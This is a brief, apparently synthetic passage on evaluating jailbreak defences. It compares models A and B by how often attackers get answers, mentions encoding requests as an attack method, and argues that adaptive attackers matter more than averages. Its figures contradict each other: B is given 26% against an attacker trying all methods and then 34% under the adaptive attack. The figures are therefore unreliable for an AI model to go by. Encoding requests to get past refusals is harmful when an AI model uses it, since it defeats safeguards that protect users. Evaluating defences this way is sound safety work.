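A has the better average at both strengths. But attackers can pick the method that works, and the average would suit attackers who picked one at random. With 100 attempts, an attacker who encodes requests gets answers to 42% of them from A and 18% from B. An attacker who tries all four methods gets 45% from A and 26% from B. B is therefore the better choice against attackers who can choose their method, although it answers 34% of requests under the adaptive attack, more than twice the 15% its average implies.
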